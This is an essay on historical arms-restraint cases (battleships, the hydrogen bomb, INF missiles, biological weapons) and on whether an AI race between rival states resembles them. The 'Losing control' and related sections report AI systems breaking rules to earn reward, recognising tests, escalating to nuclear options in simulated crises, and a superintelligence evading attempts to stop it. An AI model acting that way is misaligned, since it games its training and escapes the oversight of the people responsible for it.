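The sentence about nuclear war also repeated earlier statements. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on it in 1985, and all three countries had endorsed it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, welcomed its return but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric" (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

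A treaty among the United States, Russia and China would be harder to design than the ones the two superpowers signed. China has consistently refused to negotiate reductions, saying that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Equal limits would either let China build up to the American and Russian level or require those two countries to come down to China's. China also has the most to fear from even a limited missile defense, so it would have good reason to ask for limits on such defenses in return for limits on its warheads. The three leaders left missile defense out of the declaration.

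## Which other weapons have rivals tried to give up together, and when did it work?

Besides missile defenses, governments have considered jointly giving up battleships, hydrogen bombs, intermediate-range missiles and biological weapons. Five naval powers limited their battleships until the end of 1936. Washington and Moscow did without ground-launched intermediate-range missiles for about 30 years. The United States never offered the Soviet Union a ban on hydrogen bombs. Most countries are still parties to the treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale almost from the start.

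### Battleships

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns when a typical battleship had four. It could also sustain almost 21 knots, while older battleships managed 15 to 18 and risked breaking down. It made every earlier battleship obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), critics have complained ever since that the navy threw away its own lead. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, agrees that the ship erased Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opportunity.

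The criticism is a little unfair, because the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning ships of the same kind. If Britain had waited, its old fleet would have lost its value anyway, and another navy would have had the head start. Admiral John Fisher, the man behind the ship, may not have wanted a battleship race. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, argues that Fisher hoped to replace battleships with submarines and fast, heavily armed cruisers. The navy's budget for 1905–06 included four big cruisers and only one battleship.

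Britain and Germany still raced to build battleships. When war came in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17. Despite heavy spending by both countries, Germany had not caught up and Britain had only kept the lead it already had. Worldwide, navies had completed 92 such ships by 1914, at £2 million to £3 million each, for a total of roughly £184 million to £276 million.

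Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty from 1911, publicly invited Germany three times to join Britain in a "holiday" from building battleships, according to the International Churchill Society (2015). The British minister Richard Haldane had gone to Berlin for talks in February 1912. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* concludes that such talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept a deal that put it at a disadvantage. A holiday would have preserved Britain's lead, and German naval leaders would not admit they had lost the race. Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which Britain would not do.

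After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large warship-building programs that their finance ministers dreaded paying for. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. Five powers signed a treaty three months later.

| | Total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | Total tonnage of aircraft carriers |
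|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building one for ten years. Signatories had six months to make surplus ships useless for war, for example by removing the guns and ammunition, and another year to finish sinking them or breaking them up.

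Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would hold back the American fleet too. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This restriction would have made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. American codebreakers were reading Japanese cables, so Hughes had a good idea of what Tokyo would accept.

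Each government told the others when it began a new ship and how large it would be. No inspectors visited the shipyards, but spies and newspapers could check most of what governments reported. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. The British Admiralty thought other countries could hide small excesses in tonnage, but that these would not matter much.

The treaty saved a lot of money, but it did not end the competition. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them. It also let each power turn two surplus capital ships into large aircraft carriers. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers. The 1930 London treaty limited them for the United States, Britain and Japan, and extended the pause in battleship construction through 1936 (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

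Many Japanese admirals hated the limits. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi forced the London treaty through, and an assassin shot him weeks later. Admirals who opposed the treaties then pushed their supporters out of the navy's leadership. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. In January 1936 its delegates walked out of another London conference because the United States and Britain would not grant Japan an equal fleet.

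By then the United States and Britain also had less reason to save the treaty. In the 1920s their politicians had thought that cutting spending on warships would help the economy, but during the Depression they came to believe the opposite. They were also confident of winning a naval arms race against Japan.

The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the naval treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenseless in 1941. Many Japanese concluded after the war that their country had done well under the limits and might have avoided disaster by keeping them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, most historians now agree that the treaties reduced tension and spending for a time but depended on the politics around them. That seems right, because a limit on battleships could not settle the conflict over Japan's aims in China.

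### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Two months later the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb more powerful by adding cheap fuel, and the committee was considering one 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the atomic bombs of the day (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

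In October 1949, all eight members at a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred a conditional offer in which President Truman would declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge not to proceed" with it.

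Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work without inspectors because instruments outside a country could very probably detect preparations advanced enough to lead to a test. The committee had also agreed that nobody could be sure a design worked without setting it off, and that a working weapon might take many tests. A country that cheated would therefore have to reveal itself before it had a reliable weapon. A ban on MIRV flight tests would have worked in much the same way.

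They also argued that the United States did not need to build the hydrogen bomb first. If another country built or used one, the American stockpile of atomic bombs would allow "adequate 'military' retaliation". This mattered because, as Jervis noted, people in the debate who feared a Soviet lead saw no choice but to build the bomb.

The strongest objection was that a detector would pick up a test but not the years of secret work before it. The committee gave a determined American effort a better than even chance of success within five years, so if the United States had waited for a Soviet test before starting, it might have spent several years without a weapon that the Soviet Union already had. The majority replied that retaliation with many atomic bombs would be about as effective. Later tests support this reply, at least for the early 1950s. In November 1952 the United States exploded an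 atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, while the first Soviet bomb to use fusion, tested in August 1953, yielded about 400 kilotons.

Another objection was that Stalin would never have kept such a pledge. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet scientists were already working on the bomb before the committee met. Sakharov's account is strong evidence against the majority's plan for unconditional restraint, but weaker evidence against the conditional pledge, which would have let the United States go ahead as soon as it detected a Soviet test.

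Truman made no such offer, and on January 31, 1950, he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The United States exploded its first full-scale device, which yielded about ten megatons, in November 1952. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll was far more powerful than its designers had predicted, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design in November 1955, so the American lead lasted about three years.

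Fermi still defended the idea when he testified at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954. He said he had thought "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

The hydrogen bomb left both countries exposed to much greater destruction, and neither kept an advantage for long. It is harder to say whether it also made war more likely, because light, powerful hydrogen warheads made it practical to put effective missiles on submarines, which gave both sides a more secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The pledge is therefore easier to defend as a way to limit the destruction of a nuclear war than as a way to prevent one.

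### Intermediate-range missiles in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometers. It could reach all of Western Europe but not the continental United States. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to base 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Most would be slow cruise missiles, but 108 would be Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles that could hit the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, compared with about half an hour for an ICBM launched from the United States.

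Soviet planners feared that Pershing IIs would destroy their command centers before anyone could order retaliation. In Ellsberg's terms, this raised S, the damage the Soviet Union expected if it waited and the other side struck first. The missiles also left less time to check whether a warning was false. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20 to strengthen its position in Europe, but within a few years it was in more danger than before, because hundreds of new warheads in Western Europe were aimed at Soviet targets.

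President Reagan proposed in November 1981 that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviet Union had already deployed its own and saw no reason to trade them for American missiles that did not yet exist. Its negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

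Satellites could not track missiles that moved by truck at night, so this treaty needed inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the best account of how the two sides agreed on them. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realized they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA even suggested doing without inspections.

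The two sides solved this by limiting inspections to visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring outside one missile factory in each country. A sensor at the Soviet factory could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders could still have hidden a few missiles, but not a large, trained force.

The INF Treaty's complete ban also made checking easier, because a single new missile was proof of a violation. Under a limit of 200 missiles, an inspector who saw one would have to work out whether the total exceeded 200.

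Gorbachev probably mattered as much as the sensor. Jervis thought that arms control succeeded in these years more because of changes inside the Soviet Union than because of clever techniques. Coe and Vaynman partly agree, finding that the Soviet leadership came to believe its generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A Soviet leader who expected an American attack might have found the same inspections much more dangerous.

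The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of the kinds of missiles it banned. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy such missiles.

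### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program without asking for anything in return. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable, since they acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Officials also worried that continued research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

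The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At about the time the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, it began to expand its own biological weapons program. It set up a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat, and the program came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak in 1980 but could not prove what had happened.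 In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the program. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

It is hard to see what the Soviet Union gained. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and this one killed Soviet citizens. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspectors nobody could have shown them otherwise.

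Inspections would still have been difficult, because a plant that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a small stock of germs can grow into a large one within weeks. In 1991 the United States already knew about the Soviet program but opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own research on defenses against germ warfare. In 2001, after years of negotiations, it rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly for the same reason, and the convention still has no inspectors.

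### The cases compared

| Weapon | Were both sides worse off with it? | Proposal or agreement | How each side could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dreadnought battleships** | Mostly in money. Britain kept its lead over Germany but paid heavily. | Tonnage ratios and a ten-year building holiday (1922) | Spies, newspapers and exchanged data | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits expired in 1936. |
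| **Hydrogen bomb** | Probably, because a war could do far more damage. The effect on the chance of war is unclear. | A mutual pledge not to develop it (1949) | Detection of tests from a distance | Truman never offered it. Both sides had tested the weapon by 1955. |
| **Intermediate-range missiles** | Yes. Soviet missiles led to American ones with very short flight times. | A complete ban (1987) | Inspectors, factory monitors and satellites | The United States accused Russia of cheating and left in 2019. |
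| **Biological weapons** | Probably. They added little to nuclear deterrence and endangered their owners. | A complete ban (1972) | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. The ban remains in force. |
| **Missile defenses** | Probably, if each side added warheads in response. | The ABM Treaty, with small permitted systems (1972) | Satellites | The United States left in 2002. |

### Inspection and secrecy

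Rivals seldom agree to forgo weapons, even when both would be better off. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors checking for cheating might also see other things a state wants to keep hidden. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

Suppose state A must decide whether to trust its rival B to keep an agreement to forgo a new weapon. If B cheats for a year, it has a 10 percent chance of getting the weapon, which would leave it 40 points better off than keeping the agreement. If A catches B first, the agreement ends and B is 10 points worse off. Ignoring the cost of the weapon, B expects to gain 0.1 × 40 = 4 points by cheating. If A has a probability t of catching B when B has not yet succeeded, B expects to lose 0.9 × t × 10 = 9t points. B will therefore comply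 only if t is at least about 44 percent.

Now suppose A's satellites and spies give it a 20 percent chance. Inspectors could raise that to 44 percent or higher, but they would have to visit bases where they could also learn how to destroy B's forces. If B can safely allow only enough visits to raise the chance to 30 percent, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, and they will arm even though both would have preferred a deal.

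Coe and Vaynman say that without this problem, an agreement would always be possible, however quickly B could arm. If A would notice any cheating at once, B could gain no more by signing and then cheating than by arming openly without an agreement. This result depends on inspectors being able to see everything relevant.

Their clearest example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials worry that the inspections threaten the regime. American officials took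 the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". The French might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend them.

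The Cold War evidence is somewhat weaker. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries froze their missile launchers without inspections, and Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites introduced in between. But the Soviet Union was far behind in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had caught up in ICBMs. Either the satellites or the Soviet gains could explain why the later talks succeeded.

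They also have trouble explaining governments that expect to win. In their view, a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply through a treaty. But the rival would have to give up its chance of catching up, which Germany would not do before 1914. Nixon's refusal to freeze American MIRVs is also hard to explain by inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that today, too, both sides must be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

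Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore works best for rivals that both want a limit but cannot agree on how to check it. The arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over the past two centuries, though the secrecy problem may not have caused all of it.

### Speed, usefulness and counting

The same example shows why some weapons are easier to limit than others. If B's chance of getting the weapon within a year falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, A needs only about an 8 percent chance of catching B, instead of 44 percent. Battleships and missile-defense radars took years to build, so outside observers had time to notice. A country with a vaccine industry could produce biological weapons much faster.

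The time needed for breakout also determines how much warning a withdrawal clause provides. A country had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty and six months' to leave the ABM Treaty. Both periods were shorter than the time needed to build what the treaty banned, so the other side could respond before the balance changed much. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys these two treaties and several others, including the biological weapons ban. None of them listed specific conditions for ending the whole agreement, and they mostly covered withdrawal by a single member.

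A can also accept a lower chance of catching B if cheating would give B less of a military advantage. If the new weapon would leave B 10 points better off instead of 40, A needs only an 11 percent chance of catching it. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons is easier to check than a limit of zero, because ten hidden bombs change little if the rival has 100 and a great deal if it has none. A complete ban still had an advantage for SS-20s and Pershing IIs because it made hidden missiles easier to recognize, and a few of them would not have been decisive when both sides still had thousands of other warheads.

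Finally, inspectors or satellites have to be able to count what an agreement limits. Battleships, silos and large radars are easy to count, but it is harder to count the warheads inside a missile, or soldiers in a country with conscription, where every man of military age is a potential soldier. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. It argues that these are hardest to limit when the two uses look alike and the technology is spread widely through the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors then have to look almost everywhere.

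None of this guarantees that an agreement will last. Battleships were slow to build and easy to count, but Japan still left the treaty limiting them. A treaty's members have to keep wanting it, and new leaders may not. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarizes Vaynman's argument that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a leadership transition, can also help rivals reach agreements. Gorbachev's rise fits this argument well, but political upheaval in Japan had the opposite effect.

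### Do states give up only what they do not want?

In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that rivals hostile enough to need arms control would be too hostile to agree on anything important. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) cites him and makes a related argument, that governments with hostile aims will not limit the weapons they consider critical to those aims. If this is correct, successful treaties are weak evidence about whether states will give up weapons they badly want, because those treaties rarely cover such weapons.

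Countries have generally kept two treaties that required them to give up little. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans them on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. A bomb in orbit costs more than one on a missile and passes over its target only at certain times. A missile fixed to the seabed is harder to maintain than one on a submarine, and an enemy that has found it can find it again because it doesn't move.

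The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union when it wanted something close to an orbital weapon. In the late 1960s, the Soviets deployed 18 missiles that could each send a warhead part of the way around the earth to approach the United States from the south. The United States did not call this a violation, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit.

The other cases are more mixed, because the governments gave up weapons they had wanted enough to buy. Many of the 2,692 missiles that the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed under the INF Treaty were nearly new. In 1921 Japan was building a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history. But American and Japanese politicians were looking for a way to stop paying for these ships, and Gorbachev had decided that the Soviet SS-20 missile was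 a mistake.

The ABM Treaty falls in between, since neither government was sure that the defenses it gave up would work. The biological weapons ban is the strongest evidence for the skeptics' view. The United States gave up weapons it thought it could do without, and the Soviet Union, which wanted them, signed and kept building them.

But a state's desire for a weapon may depend on whether its rival has one. In a stag hunt, each side would rather go without the weapon if the other does too. Someone who looked only at a successful agreement might conclude that neither side had ever wanted the weapon, though both would have built it if they had expected the other to. American planners in the 1960s took Soviet missile defense seriously enough to add thousands of warheads. Without the ABM Treaty, both countries might have built larger defenses in the 1970s, even with little enthusiasm for them.

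The two sides can also reach an agreement while wanting different things from it. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and uses the ABM Treaty to show that a government can pursue all of them at once. Some officials may support a limit because it makes war less likely, and others because it stops the rival's better program. Such a treaty can restrict a weapon that one side wants, if that side gets something it values more.

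The skeptics are right that the successes are not a fair sample. Of the five cases, the INF Treaty is the best evidence that rivals can give up a useful weapon they already have, and it came during an unusual improvement in relations.

A ban on a weapon that no country wants at the time can become important later. In February 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon that it would place in orbit to destroy satellites. Russia denied it. That April, it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on countries to respect the Outer Space Treaty's ban on orbiting nuclear weapons and not to develop such weapons.

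## Would advanced AI leave rival states less secure in the same way?

Whether two rivals would both be worse off with advanced AI than without it depends on how much military power a lead would bring one of them, how the other would respond, and how likely people are to lose control of the AI.

Most of the debate is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built it by late 2026. Some writers discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most such tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Writers disagree about whether either would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

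### Could a lead defeat a nuclear deterrent?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrents too. AI might find missile submarines and mobile launchers, or enable a missile defense that stopped any weapons left after a first strike.

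They also expect superintelligence to speed up military research of every kind. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

An attacker has to find nearly all of a rival's submarines. Suppose the rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With a 99 percent chance for each, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. A rival with only two submarines at sea would lose both 81 percent of the time even if the chance for each were 90 percent. But the chances might not be independent, because a single breakthrough in sensors could expose every submarine at once.

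Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how an AGI race might affect stability. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other skeptics expect spies to carry any breakthrough abroad, or point out that even a brilliant design has to be procured and produced. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, since the leading state would have to be confident of escaping disastrous retaliation.

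The skeptics seem to have the better case when the target state has a large nuclear force, because an attacker would have to destroy every submarine. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible superweapons but don't estimate how well any of them would work. But the skeptics have to assume that countermeasures will defeat methods nobody has invented yet.

A lead in AI could also threaten a rival's ability to govern itself. Patell and Guest mention devastating cyberattacks and highly skillful influence operations. Nuclear retaliation is a weak deterrent against these because the victim may not know who was responsible and would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over propaganda.

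Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. American analysts overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, even though they could photograph the missiles and track them in flight. Analysts could easily make larger mistakes about a rival's AI, because AI is harder to count than missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise.

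Armed forces might also hand decisions to AI to save time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Those models are now several generations old, and a simulated crisis is weak evidence about a real one.

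### Would a rival race, sabotage or attack?

In 2024 an advisory commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking a race.

A country that is behind can learn from the leader, as the Soviet Union did from American nuclear research. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up. These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of American or Chinese abilities, but they show why a leader might be able to pause briefly but not indefinitely.

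A rival that cannot catch up might attack instead. Suppose it expects to lose 80 if another state dominates it and 100 in a nuclear war. It thinks an attack on the leader's data centers has a 20 percent chance of causing a nuclear war and a 50 percent chance of stopping the project. Attacking then adds an expected loss of 20 from war (0.2 × 100) and, if the project would otherwise have led to domination, prevents an expected loss of 40 (0.5 × 80). Attacking therefore looks better only if the rival thinks domination is more than 50 percent likely. If the attack had only a 20 percent chance of stopping the project, it would prevent an expected loss of at most 16 (0.2 × 80), so it would never be worth the risk.

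Doubts about AI may help keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The researchers also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that clear signs of AI rapidly improving itself could change leaders' minds. An AI race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

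Patell and Guest observe that experts differ widely on how likely a preventive war is. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. But the game's premise, a race for AI that would transform the world, includes much of what skeptics doubt.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could produce a stable standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to monopolize superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. They think the AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage.

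They describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state might start by spying, then use hackers or insiders to damage a training run without anyone noticing. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that a data center relies on, and then fire missiles at the data center itself. Putting the computers deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

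Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI powers could agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the superpowers agreed in the ABM Treaty to leave themselves open to retaliation. They also recommend building data centers far from cities and letting rivals see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial services.

MAIM would require much harder judgments than nuclear deterrence, because a government would have to act before its rival succeeds rather than retaliate after an attack it is almost certain to notice. It may start a war over a harmless project if it acts too early, or find that the rival already has its advantage if it waits too long. Schelling's players faced a similar choice when each had to decide whether the other was about to attack.

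*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. Their own proposal faces some of the same difficulty, although a state can spy on its rival without permission.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM risks military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. This is a serious problem because every company has good commercial reasons to protect itself from hackers. MAIM also requires leaders to take superintelligence seriously enough to risk war over it, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that they do.

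If MAIM worked, it would remove the reward for building superintelligence unilaterally, and states might hold back without a treaty. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable than a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centers. But sabotage may only delay a project, and the victim may never realize that anyone was trying to deter it.

### Losing control

A MIRV was dangerous because of what its owner might do with it and what the other side feared. A superintelligent system might also act against its owner's wishes and evade attempts to stop it. If that happened, even a project in a peaceful country could harm everyone, including states that had never felt threatened by it.

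Some Manhattan Project scientists had a similar worry, that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. Nobody can do such a calculation for superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more rather than fall behind.

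Experts disagree about how large the risk is. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if fully automated AI research runs at full speed. Rendall and colleagues are less certain, but they report that some AI systems have knowingly broken rules to earn a reward in training and that the most advanced can often tell when they are being tested. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, since power-seeking AI would not necessarily cause one.

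If two states each run an AI project with an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent. Racing could raise that risk further by leaving both less time for safety work.

Both states are worse off only if this danger outweighs the benefits, which could include new medicines and much faster economic growth. If a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as the benefits are good, the expected harm equals the expected benefit when the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. States could keep using weaker systems while they learned to control stronger ones, so waiting would not have to mean giving up the benefits forever.

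### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or neither?

Which game two states are in depends partly on how likely they think loss of control is. Suppose state A gains 10 if it alone builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, and loses 10 if only its rival B does. If anyone loses control, both states lose 100. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so A's possible gain and loss average to zero, but the chance of losing control is one and a half times as high as with one project. The table uses these invented numbers to give A's average payoffs for three estimates, also invented, of the chance that a single project leads to loss of control.

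| What happens | 4% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 5.6 | −1 | −12 |
| Both build | −6 | −15 | −30 |
| Only B builds | −13.6 | −19 | −28 |
| **Game, if B sees it the same way** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Neither. Both hold back. |

At a 4 percent risk, A is tempted to build whether or not B does. At 10 percent, A would build only out of fear that B will. At 20 percent, A holds back even if B builds, because a second project would add too much risk.

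Large civilian benefits can remove the conflict. Suppose each state that builds also gains 10 from new medicines and economic growth, provided nobody loses control. At a 4 percent risk, A then gets 3.4 if both build, which is more than it gets if neither builds. Both states prefer to build, and neither has a reason to want a ban.

The stag hunt may still require a lot of trust. In the 10 percent column, A holds back only if it thinks B is less than 20 percent likely to build. Katzke and Futerman, who also think the situation is a stag hunt, use payoffs that favor holding back much more. Each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to what governments believe.

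*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the size of the leader's advantage and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. When two states are nearly level, they tend to race unless they think losing control of the AI would be very harmful. With a larger gap, the leader may pause out of fear of disaster, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. This situation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and reassuring the laggard would not stop it from racing. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, since a state might race and gain nothing.

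Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on expert surveys. They argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Such polls are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing would do in a close race.

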